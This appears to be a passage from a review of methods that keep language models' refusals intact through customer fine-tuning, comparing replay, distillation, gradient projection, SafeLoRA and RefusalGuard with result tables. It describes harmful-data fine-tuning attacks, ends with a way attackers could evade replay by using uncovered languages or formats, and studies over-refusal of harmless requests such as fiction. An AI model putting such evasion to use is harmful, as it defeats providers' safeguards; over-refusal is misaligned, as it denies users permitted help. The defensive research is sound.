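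Adding false information did not work as well as filtering. O'Brien and colleagues mixed documents with incorrect biology into the final stage of pretraining, hoping to make the dangerous facts harder to relearn. The models learned those facts slightly more slowly on one test, but their scores on others often rose.

Filtering can also fail for knowledge if a model can work out the missing facts. Li and colleagues built an artificial world in which drugs cause good or bad outcomes, and trained 135-million-parameter models on descriptions of it. They counted a text as harmful only if it started from a bad outcome and named a drug that would cause it. Warnings that started from the drug and described its side effects were harmless. The researchers tested five versions of the data, including these four:

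| Treatment of the data | Harmful answers after harmless fine-tuning | Accuracy on harmless questions |
|---|---|---|
| Remove harmful texts | 43.2% | – |
| Rewrite harmful texts as warnings | 62.0% | – |
| Remove every mention of a bad outcome | Close to 0% | 53.9% |
| Remove harmful texts and add reflections | 2.2% | 75.0% |

When only the harmful texts were removed, the models could still reverse the warnings to find a drug that causes a given harm. Removing the warnings as well prevented this but lowered accuracy on harmless questions by about 20 points. O'Brien and colleagues' filter avoided such a drop because most of what it removed had little bearing on their general tests. Some facts, such as drug interactions, protect one person and endanger another. A useful model has to learn them, so safety again depends on refusal.

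## How can refusal be kept through later fine-tuning?

Whoever runs the later fine-tuning, such as a company that offers it as a service, can protect refusal during training by including examples of refusal or limiting how training changes the model. They can also filter the data beforehand or repair the model afterwards.

### Rehearsing answers and rehearsing scores

Replay can use stored safety examples in two ways, and one loss covers both:

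L = L_task + β L_replay + α L_match

L_task is the ordinary loss on the customer's examples. L_replay is the same kind of loss on the safety examples, so minimizing it raises the probability of the stored responses. L_match, the logit distillation term, is the average squared difference between the model's scores (logits) for each possible next token and the original model's scores.

The two safety terms have different effects when the original model is imperfect. If it refuses a harmful request with probability 0.6, supervised replay keeps pushing that probability towards 1, whereas distillation holds it at 0.6. If the model had only two possible tokens, and α and β were both 1, the two terms together would settle at about 0.72. Distillation also preserves the original model's refusals of certain harmless requests. Replay can correct these refusals, but only if the stored examples include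 harmless prompts with helpful answers.

### Separating the two effects

*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) tested each term alone and both together. It used LoRA to fine-tune Mistral 7B Instruct and Llama 3 8B Instruct on three tasks in turn: completing Python code, summarizing German texts and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples. The same 500 safety examples accompanied all three tasks: 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests with helpful answers.

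The original models had opposite weaknesses. Mistral answered 52.1% of the harmful requests in a test called HarmBench, while Llama answered only 5.8% but refused 72.4% of the harmless prompts in a difficult part of OR-Bench. These are averages over three task orders, measured after the last task:

| Training | Mistral: ASR | Mistral: harmless refused, OR-Bench / XSTest | Llama: ASR | Llama: harmless refused, OR-Bench / XSTest |
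|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% / 4.8% | 5.8% | 72.4% / 4.8% |
| Task data only | 69.6% | 3.9% / 2.8% | 38.3% | 11.1% / 3.5% |
| Supervised replay | 1.0% | 66.4% / 28.0% | 1.2% | 77.2% / 24.9% |
| Distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% / 7.9% | 4.9% | 74.9% / 4.5% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% / 17.3% | 1.4% | 72.3% / 10.5% |

On Mistral, supervised replay lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 51.1 percentage points relative to the original model, but raised over-refusal on OR-Bench by 53.4 points. Distillation changed ASR and over-refusal by only 5.4 and 5.1 points, respectively. It prevented the damage from fine-tuning but left Mistral almost as likely to answer harmful requests as the original model. Combining the two methods kept most of replay's reduction in ASR with somewhat less over-refusal.

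Whether replay improved Mistral overall depends on the over-refusal test. One overall score averages the share of harmful requests the model did not answer and the share of harmless OR-Bench prompts it did answer. This score was 67.5% for the original model and 66.3% after supervised replay, so by this measure replay only exchanged one kind of error for another. If XSTest replaces OR-Bench, the score rises from 71.6% to 85.5% with supervised replay and to 87.8% with both terms. A developer would need to know which test better matches the questions real users ask.

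The high over-refusal may also come more from the choice of examples than from replay itself. The harmful prompts were direct requests, while the harmless ones were phrased like attempts to get around a safeguard. A model could fit both kinds by refusing direct questions about sensitive subjects and answering elaborate ones. It would then over-refuse on XSTest and OR-Bench, where most questions are direct. Harmless prompts that closely resemble the harmful ones would be a better choice, for reasons given in the section on how many safety examples are needed.

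Changing the mixture reduced over-refusal but raised the attack success rate. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated two of the Mistral runs with both terms and equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples. In one run, over-refusal on OR-Bench fell from 58.8% to 48.0%, and the attack success rate rose from 8.3% to 13.8%. In the other, over-refusal fell from 64.6% to 50.0%, and the attack success rate rose from 6.7% to 7.9%.

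Filtering the stored examples favoured distillation. The researchers kept only harmful prompts that the original model refused and harmless prompts that it answered. With unfiltered prompts, distillation would also have preserved the model's tendency to comply with some of the harmful ones.

The study reports that the effects of the replay and distillation terms are not additive, but much of this is unavoidable because the attack success rate (ASR) cannot fall below zero. Compared with training on task data only, replay lowered Mistral's ASR by 68.6 points and distillation lowered it by 22.9, so additive effects would take the rate from 69.6% to −21.9%. The interaction is therefore weak evidence of how the two terms work inside the model.

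None of the methods noticeably affected what the models learned about the tasks. Mistral's average code-completion score, for example, stayed between 53.2 and 54.1.

### The order of the tasks

Without replay, the final ASR depended heavily on which task came last. This table averages the two possible orders for each final task:

| Last task | Mistral: ASR | Llama: ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 75.4% | 47.7% |
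| German summaries | 68.2% | 30.9% |
| Python code | 62.5% | 22.1% |

Science questions raised Llama's attack success rate (ASR) only from 5.8% to 10.4% when they came first, less than either other task did, but added 13 to 22 points when they came last, after earlier tasks had already raised it. The larger increase therefore can't be explained simply by science questions containing the riskiest examples. Testing each customer's dataset on the original model could underestimate its effect on an already fine-tuned model.

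Code training sometimes lowered the attack success rate (ASR), in one sequence from 72.9% to 57.9% for Mistral. The model may have regained some refusals, or learning to complete code may have made it worse at writing useful answers. Reading a sample of the answers would show which explanation is right. Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue for measuring capability alongside safety for this sort of reason.

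With replay and distillation together, the order made little difference. ASR ended between 6.2% and 8.8% for Mistral and between 0.8% and 2.1% for Llama across all six orders.

### Starting from a safer model, and adding harmful data

Distillation looks better when the model is safer to begin with. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) first aligned Llama 2 7B on 10,000 examples, half of them harmless, then fine-tuned it with LoRA for three epochs on maths, film reviews or code. Ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K's maths problems raised the average attack success rate on three tests to 66.0%. With distillation on 250 stored safety examples, the rate ended at 0.5%, but accuracy on new maths problems was 22.0%, compared with 24.8% after ordinary fine-tuning.

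The researchers also replaced part of the maths data with harmful examples. They compared distillation with Lisa, which alternates between training on safety data and on the customer's data, and with a method called Learning without Forgetting. The latter needs no safety data. It keeps the model's final internal activations on the customer's own prompts close to those of the original model. The table shows ASR:

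| Method | No harmful data | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% | 84.8% |
| Distillation | 0.5% | 2.3% | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| Lisa | 0.0% | 1.8% | 3.9% | 7.1% |
| Learning without Forgetting | 2.8% | 2.7% | 55.6% | 59.9% |

Safety examples give distillation a separate signal that harmful data cannot remove. Learning without Forgetting has to preserve safety using the customer's prompts, and on the harmful ones the task loss trains the model towards the opposite behaviour. Its figure at 10% needs checking, because the paper's main tables list the same attack success rates for it with and without harmful data on all three tasks (2.7%, 2.1% and 4.3%), which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

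Distillation also worked with fewer examples. With 10% harmful data, cutting the stored set from 250 examples to 50 raised ASR only from 2.3% to 3.5%. Supervised replay, using the approach of Bianchi and colleagues, had an ASR of 5.8% with 250 examples. Replay had the lower ASR on Mistral, but the two results are consistent because the original model here was already safe, so distillation had little harmful behaviour to preserve.

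With 10% harmful data, the model refused an average of 14.4% of harmless prompts across three tests after distillation, 18.0% after Lisa and 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. Alssum and colleagues suggest that the additional safety data made the first two models more cautious. But their comparison doesn't include the aligned model before fine-tuning, so distillation may only have preserved over-refusal that was already there. The results on Llama 3 make this explanation more likely.

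### When the original safety data are unavailable

Because few developers publish their safety data, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, have the model write its own. The procedure has four steps:

1. A prompt template asks the model for requests about particular safety subjects, and the model then answers each one.
2. Filters remove requests that are trivial, garbled, repetitive or off the subject.
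3. A separate safety classifier finds unsafe answers, usually less than 10% of the total, and the researchers replace them with revised ones.
4. The resulting examples make up 10% of the fine-tuning data, with equal numbers of revised and unrevised examples where there are enough revised ones.

The researchers fine-tuned four models on each of five harmless tasks and repeated every run three times. They compared the generated data with two public datasets, and with the original safety data for OLMo 2, the only model for which these were available. This table gives the average share of harmful answers on four safety tests:

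| Safety data added | OLMo 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95% | 6.28% | 16.41% | 45.54% |
| AEGIS | 2.53% | 3.62% | 11.78% | 12.81% |
| BeaverTails | 14.01% | 31.60% | 42.21% | 43.42% |
| Original data | 0.60% | – | – | – |
| Model's own data | 0.50% | 0.58% | 10.70% | 13.68% |

The model's own data worked about as well as the original data on OLMo 2. But OLMo 2 lost so little safety in these experiments that this is a weak test of whether the model's own data can replace the original. The BeaverTails results show that adding a dataset described as safety data can do more harm than adding nothing.

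Fang and colleagues also argue from theory that the generated data resemble the original. Using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence D, they split the difference between the two datasets into

D(original ‖ generated) = D(original prompts ‖ generated prompts) + average D(original responses ‖ model's responses)

The last term averages over the original prompts. The paper describes both terms as small because the generated prompts are similar to the original ones and safety training has already taught the model to imitate the original responses. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the generated prompts scored 0.455 and the responses 0.646, compared with averages of 0.293 and 0.244 for public datasets. The generated data clearly match better, but a score of 0.455 doesn't show that the difference in prompts is negligible.

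The revised answers account for most of the benefit on Llama 3. Adding the model's raw generated data lowered the harmful share only from 6.28% to 5.91%. Filtering the requests and removing the unsafe answers brought it to 4.99%, while revising those answers brought it to 0.58%. The method therefore not only rehearses the model's existing behaviour but also teaches it to respond differently to requests where the classifier judges its answers unsafe.

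This could increase over-refusal, which the study did not measure. In one example, the model asks itself for a vivid murder scene for a crime novel and agrees to help. The researchers treat this as a failure, but many people would consider the request harmless. Training on enough revised answers to requests like this could teach a model to refuse ordinary fiction.

More generated data did not always make the models safer. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, Llama 3 gave harmful responses to 0.86% of WildJailbreak prompts with 10% generated data, but 8.07% with 30%. Fang and colleagues suggest that too much auxiliary data adds noise. A simpler possible explanation is that there were too few revised examples to make up the 30%, so unrevised ones were used for the remainder. Varying the number of unrevised examples while keeping the number of revised ones constant would test this.

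Performance on the customer's task usually fell only slightly, but Mistral's accuracy fell from 82.35% to 73.09% on WinoGrande, a test of identifying what pronouns refer to, and from 56.93% to 52.71% on medical questions.

### Removing the part of an update that harms refusal

Instead of teaching from safety examples, a developer can use them to decide which changes to block. Let g_task be the gradient on the customer's data and g_safe the average gradient on stored safety examples. If their dot product is negative, the task step would increase the safety loss. A method called A-GEM then replaces the task gradient with

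g′ = g_task − [(g_task · g_safe) / ‖g_safe‖²] g_safe

For example, if g_task = (1, −3) and g_safe = (1, 1), their dot product is −2 and the new gradient is (2, −2). Its dot product with g_safe is zero, so a small step should leave the safety loss almost unchanged. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses the same formula but then adds ρ g_safe. With ρ = 0.5, the gradient becomes (2.5, −1.5), and the step reduces the safety loss as well.

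In Alssum and colleagues' experiments, A-GEM kept the attack success rate (ASR) between 0.4% and 1.6% when the fine-tuning data was harmless. When 10% of the data was harmful, ASR rose to between 6.8% and 16.6%, worse than distillation on every task. They attribute this to the direct conflict between safety examples and harmful ones. Averaging may add to the problem, since an update can weaken refusal of one kind of request without raising the average loss on the safety examples. A-GEM's guarantee that this average won't rise also applies only to very small steps along the gradient, and AdamW's rescaling of the updates can undo it.

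Elastic weight consolidation, an older method, uses the safety examples only once. It estimates how sensitive the safety loss is to each weight, then penalizes changes to the sensitive ones:

penalty = (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ_safe)²

Fᵢ is the Fisher information for weight i, and θᵢ_safe is its value in the aligned model. In the same experiments, this penalty left ASR at 44.8% after training on GSM8K and cut the share of code problems solved from 20.7% to 8.5%. It treats each weight separately, so it can miss a damaging combination of small changes to many weights. This is a serious weakness if Guo and colleagues are right that refusal depends on a few sensitive directions, since each direction can involve many weights.

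*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses projection in the opposite direction, to protect general ability during safety training. The method takes reference examples of abilities such as truthfulness and general helpfulness, and removes from each safety gradient any part that lies along the gradients of those examples. It recomputes the protected directions regularly as the model changes. After SFT followed by direct preference optimization (DPO), the average gain across safety and general tests rose from 33.98% to 42.74% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 19.74% to 32.98% for Llama 3.1 8B. These results are evidence about how much general ability is lost in safety training, not about whether refusal survives fine-tuning on a customer's data.

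### SafeLoRA

Some constraints need no safety examples at all. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, take the protected directions from the difference between the aligned model's weights and those of its base version. For each layer,

V = W_aligned − W_base

After ordinary LoRA training, the method compares the layer's update ΔW with a transformed version CΔW, where

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

and ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If the cosine similarity between the two versions is below a threshold τ, it replaces ΔW with CΔW. This takes a fraction of a second per layer and requires no further training.

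SafeLoRA worked well on Llama 2 7B Chat. Fine-tuning the model on 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples raised its attack success rate (ASR) from 3.03% to 45.45%, and SafeLoRA reduced it to 8.79% by changing seven layers. The summary score fell only from 50.66% to 49.79%, compared with 34% before fine-tuning. After training on Alpaca, ASR was 86.67%, and SafeLoRA reduced it to 6.67%. Replay left it at 80%, but the comparison is unfair because the researchers added only ten safety examples to about 50,000 ordinary ones.

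However, the formula for C is not a true projection, because it multiplies each part of the update by σ²/‖V‖, where σ is the singular value of V in that direction. If V has singular values 0.3 and 0.4, then ‖V‖ is 0.5, the multipliers are 0.18 and 0.32, and the whole update shrinks to less than a third of its size. The true projection is V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, but if V is square and invertible, this equals the identity and leaves the update unchanged. Hsu and colleagues report that this version also improved safety, so either V was not invertible or numerical errors mattered.

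SafeLoRA may work partly by undoing the fine-tuning. When Hsu and colleagues trained Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples and then applied SafeLoRA to every layer, the model had the same attack success rate as the original (3.03%) and nearly the same MT-Bench score (6.34, compared with 6.31). Undoing the update is desirable when all the data are harmful, but not when a customer is paying for what the model learned. Shrinking the same layers' updates as much as SafeLoRA does, but without using V, would show whether the protected directions matter.

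Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's results suggest the same explanation. On Llama 3, SafeLoRA with τ = 0.5 lowered ASR from 38.3% to 20.3% and raised over-refusal on OR-Bench from 11.1% to 43.7%. Both changes moved Llama slightly more than halfway back to the original model's rates of 5.8% and 72.4%, though they describe the rise in over-refusal as a drawback of the method. On Mistral, SafeLoRA did not reduce ASR at τ = 0.5. At τ = 1.0 in one task order, ASR fell from 77.5% to 50.4%, close to the original model's 52.1%. They did not measure how much of its performance on the three tasks either model retained.

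This sensitivity to τ probably explains why the method did poorly elsewhere. Alssum and colleagues found attack success rates between 24.4% and 72.4% with 10% harmful data. *SafeMERGE* (2025) tuned τ between 0.1 and 1.0 across several models. It also built the protected directions for Qwen 2 both from the base model and with a model tuned on 500 safety examples, and most of the projections were the same.

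A deeper objection to SafeLoRA is that it takes its directions from the difference between a chat model and its base version, which includes everything instruction training taught the model, from formatting to following orders. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) studied five Llama and Qwen models and found that directions taken from safety updates strengthened useful and harmful behaviour alike. It also found that safety updates and harmful updates shared directions no more than unrelated updates did. If these findings hold, no simple projection of the weights can protect refusal without affecting other behaviour.

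Related methods differ in what they protect. Vishnubhotla and colleagues describe SaLoRA, which preserves the model's activations on safety prompts, and AsFT, which keeps each training step in line with directions like those SafeLoRA uses. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) splits each weight matrix before fine-tuning, freezes the components it identifies as relevant to safety, and trains only the rest.

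### RefusalGuard and the direction of refusal

*RefusalGuard* protects directions in the activations rather than in the weights. It leaves the original model's weights fixed and trains small edits to its activations. Before training, it finds a small set of directions that control refusal in the original model. If B contains these directions and δ is an edit, the method adds a penalty proportional to

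‖BBᵀδ‖²

which is the squared size of the part of the edit that affects refusal. For an edit of (3, 4) where only the first direction controls refusal, the penalty is proportional to 9, and the model can use the second direction freely.

In the main test, ordinary LoRA training on ten harmful examples gave Llama 3.1 8B an attack success rate of 70.5% on AdvBench, compared with 0.85% for RefusalGuard. For Gemma 2 9B, the rates were 69.0% and 1.25%. RefusalGuard also lowered accuracy on maths problems, from 76.0% to 67.0% for Llama and from 70.5% to 60.4% for Gemma. Ten harmful examples contain little to learn about maths, so this loss is hard to explain as a trade-off for learning a new task more safely.

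The safety results also conflict. For the same Llama model, 21% of AdvBench responses received the highest or nearly the highest harmfulness rating, even though the attack success rate (ASR) was 0.85% and the refusal rate was 99.15%. The two rates add up to almost exactly 100% in every comparison, so ASR may measure only whether an answer looks like a refusal. Some answers could start by refusing and then give harmful details, or the harmfulness ratings could be wrong. Having people read the 21% would show which is true. The study's safety and utility measures also leave out over-refusal, which is especially important to test when a method is designed to preserve refusal.

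Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's study raises a broader question about this approach, because keeping the direction of refusal did not reliably keep models safe. They computed each model's direction from harmful and harmless prompts, much as Park and colleagues did, and compared it with the original model's direction. A similarity of 1 means that the two are identical:

| Training | Mistral: similarity | Mistral: ASR | Llama: similarity | Llama: ASR |
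|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task data only | 0.737 | 69.6% | 0.891 | 38.3% |
| Supervised replay | 0.718 | 1.0% | 0.827 | 1.2% |
| Distillation | 0.976 | 46.7% | 0.995 | 4.9% |
| Both | 0.960 | 7.1% | 0.992 | 1.4% |

Supervised replay changed the direction at least as much as unprotected fine-tuning did, but replay made the models much safer, while unprotected fine-tuning made them less safe. Mistral's direction was almost unchanged after distillation, and the model answered harmful requests about as often as before. The change in direction measures how far a model has moved from the original, but not whether it became safer or less safe.

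Protecting the direction may still be useful despite these results. Both methods that preserved it closely also kept ASR at or below the original level. That could be because the direction matters, or because distillation preserves both behaviour and activations. A developer who only wants to keep a good model as it is may still find a change in the direction a helpful warning sign.

When the researchers removed each Llama model's own refusal direction from its activations, the distilled model lost 71% of its refusals, while the replayed model lost only 6%. Replay may have taught Llama to refuse in a way that this direction doesn't capture. However, the test used only 60 harmful prompts. It also used a direction from only one layer, and a direction from another layer might have had a larger effect.

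### Data, cost and resistance to harmful examples

This table gives the best available evidence for each method. The figures in the last column come from different models, tests and harmful datasets, so only large differences mean much.

| Method | What it needs | Additional work | Over-refusal | ASR after training with harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised replay | Safety examples | Training on 5–10% more data | Large rise on Mistral | 5.8–7.2% |
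| Distillation | Safety examples and the original model's scores | The same, plus storing or recomputing scores | Close to the original model's | 1.7–5.9% |
| GR-SAP | The model and a safety classifier | Generating and revising examples | Not measured | Not tested |
| A-GEM | Safety examples | A second gradient for comparison | Not measured | 6.8–16.6% |
| SafeLoRA | Base and aligned weights | Very little, after training | Partial return to the original model's | 24.4–72.4%; 8.79% in its own paper |
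| RefusalGuard | Refusal directions from the original model | An additional penalty during training | Not measured | 0.9–3.0% after ten harmful examples |

Storing the scores for distillation can take a lot of space. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so at two bytes per score, the scores for each token of a response take up about 0.26 megabytes. Five hundred responses of 200 tokens would take about 26 gigabytes. A provider could instead keep the original model in memory and recompute the scores, which saves storage but slows training.

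SafeLoRA takes the least compute to run and needs no training data, but the provider has to choose τ, and a poor choice can leave the model unprotected. To choose it well, the provider needs harmful and harmless test prompts and a test of the customer's task. Replay needs similar tests to set the mixture of refusals and helpful answers.

If a provider's original model already refuses the right requests, distillation is the method with the best evidence so far. It needs few examples, works even when nearly a third of the customer's data is harmful, and leaves the over-refusal rate mostly unchanged. Supervised replay suits a model that answers too many harmful requests, provided the stored set includes enough harmless requests that closely resemble the harmful ones.

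The harmful datasets in these experiments were not adapted to the defence. A customer who knew that a provider replayed refusals of direct requests could upload harmful examples in a language or format that those refusals did not cover. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that attackers might find a way around SafeLoRA too.
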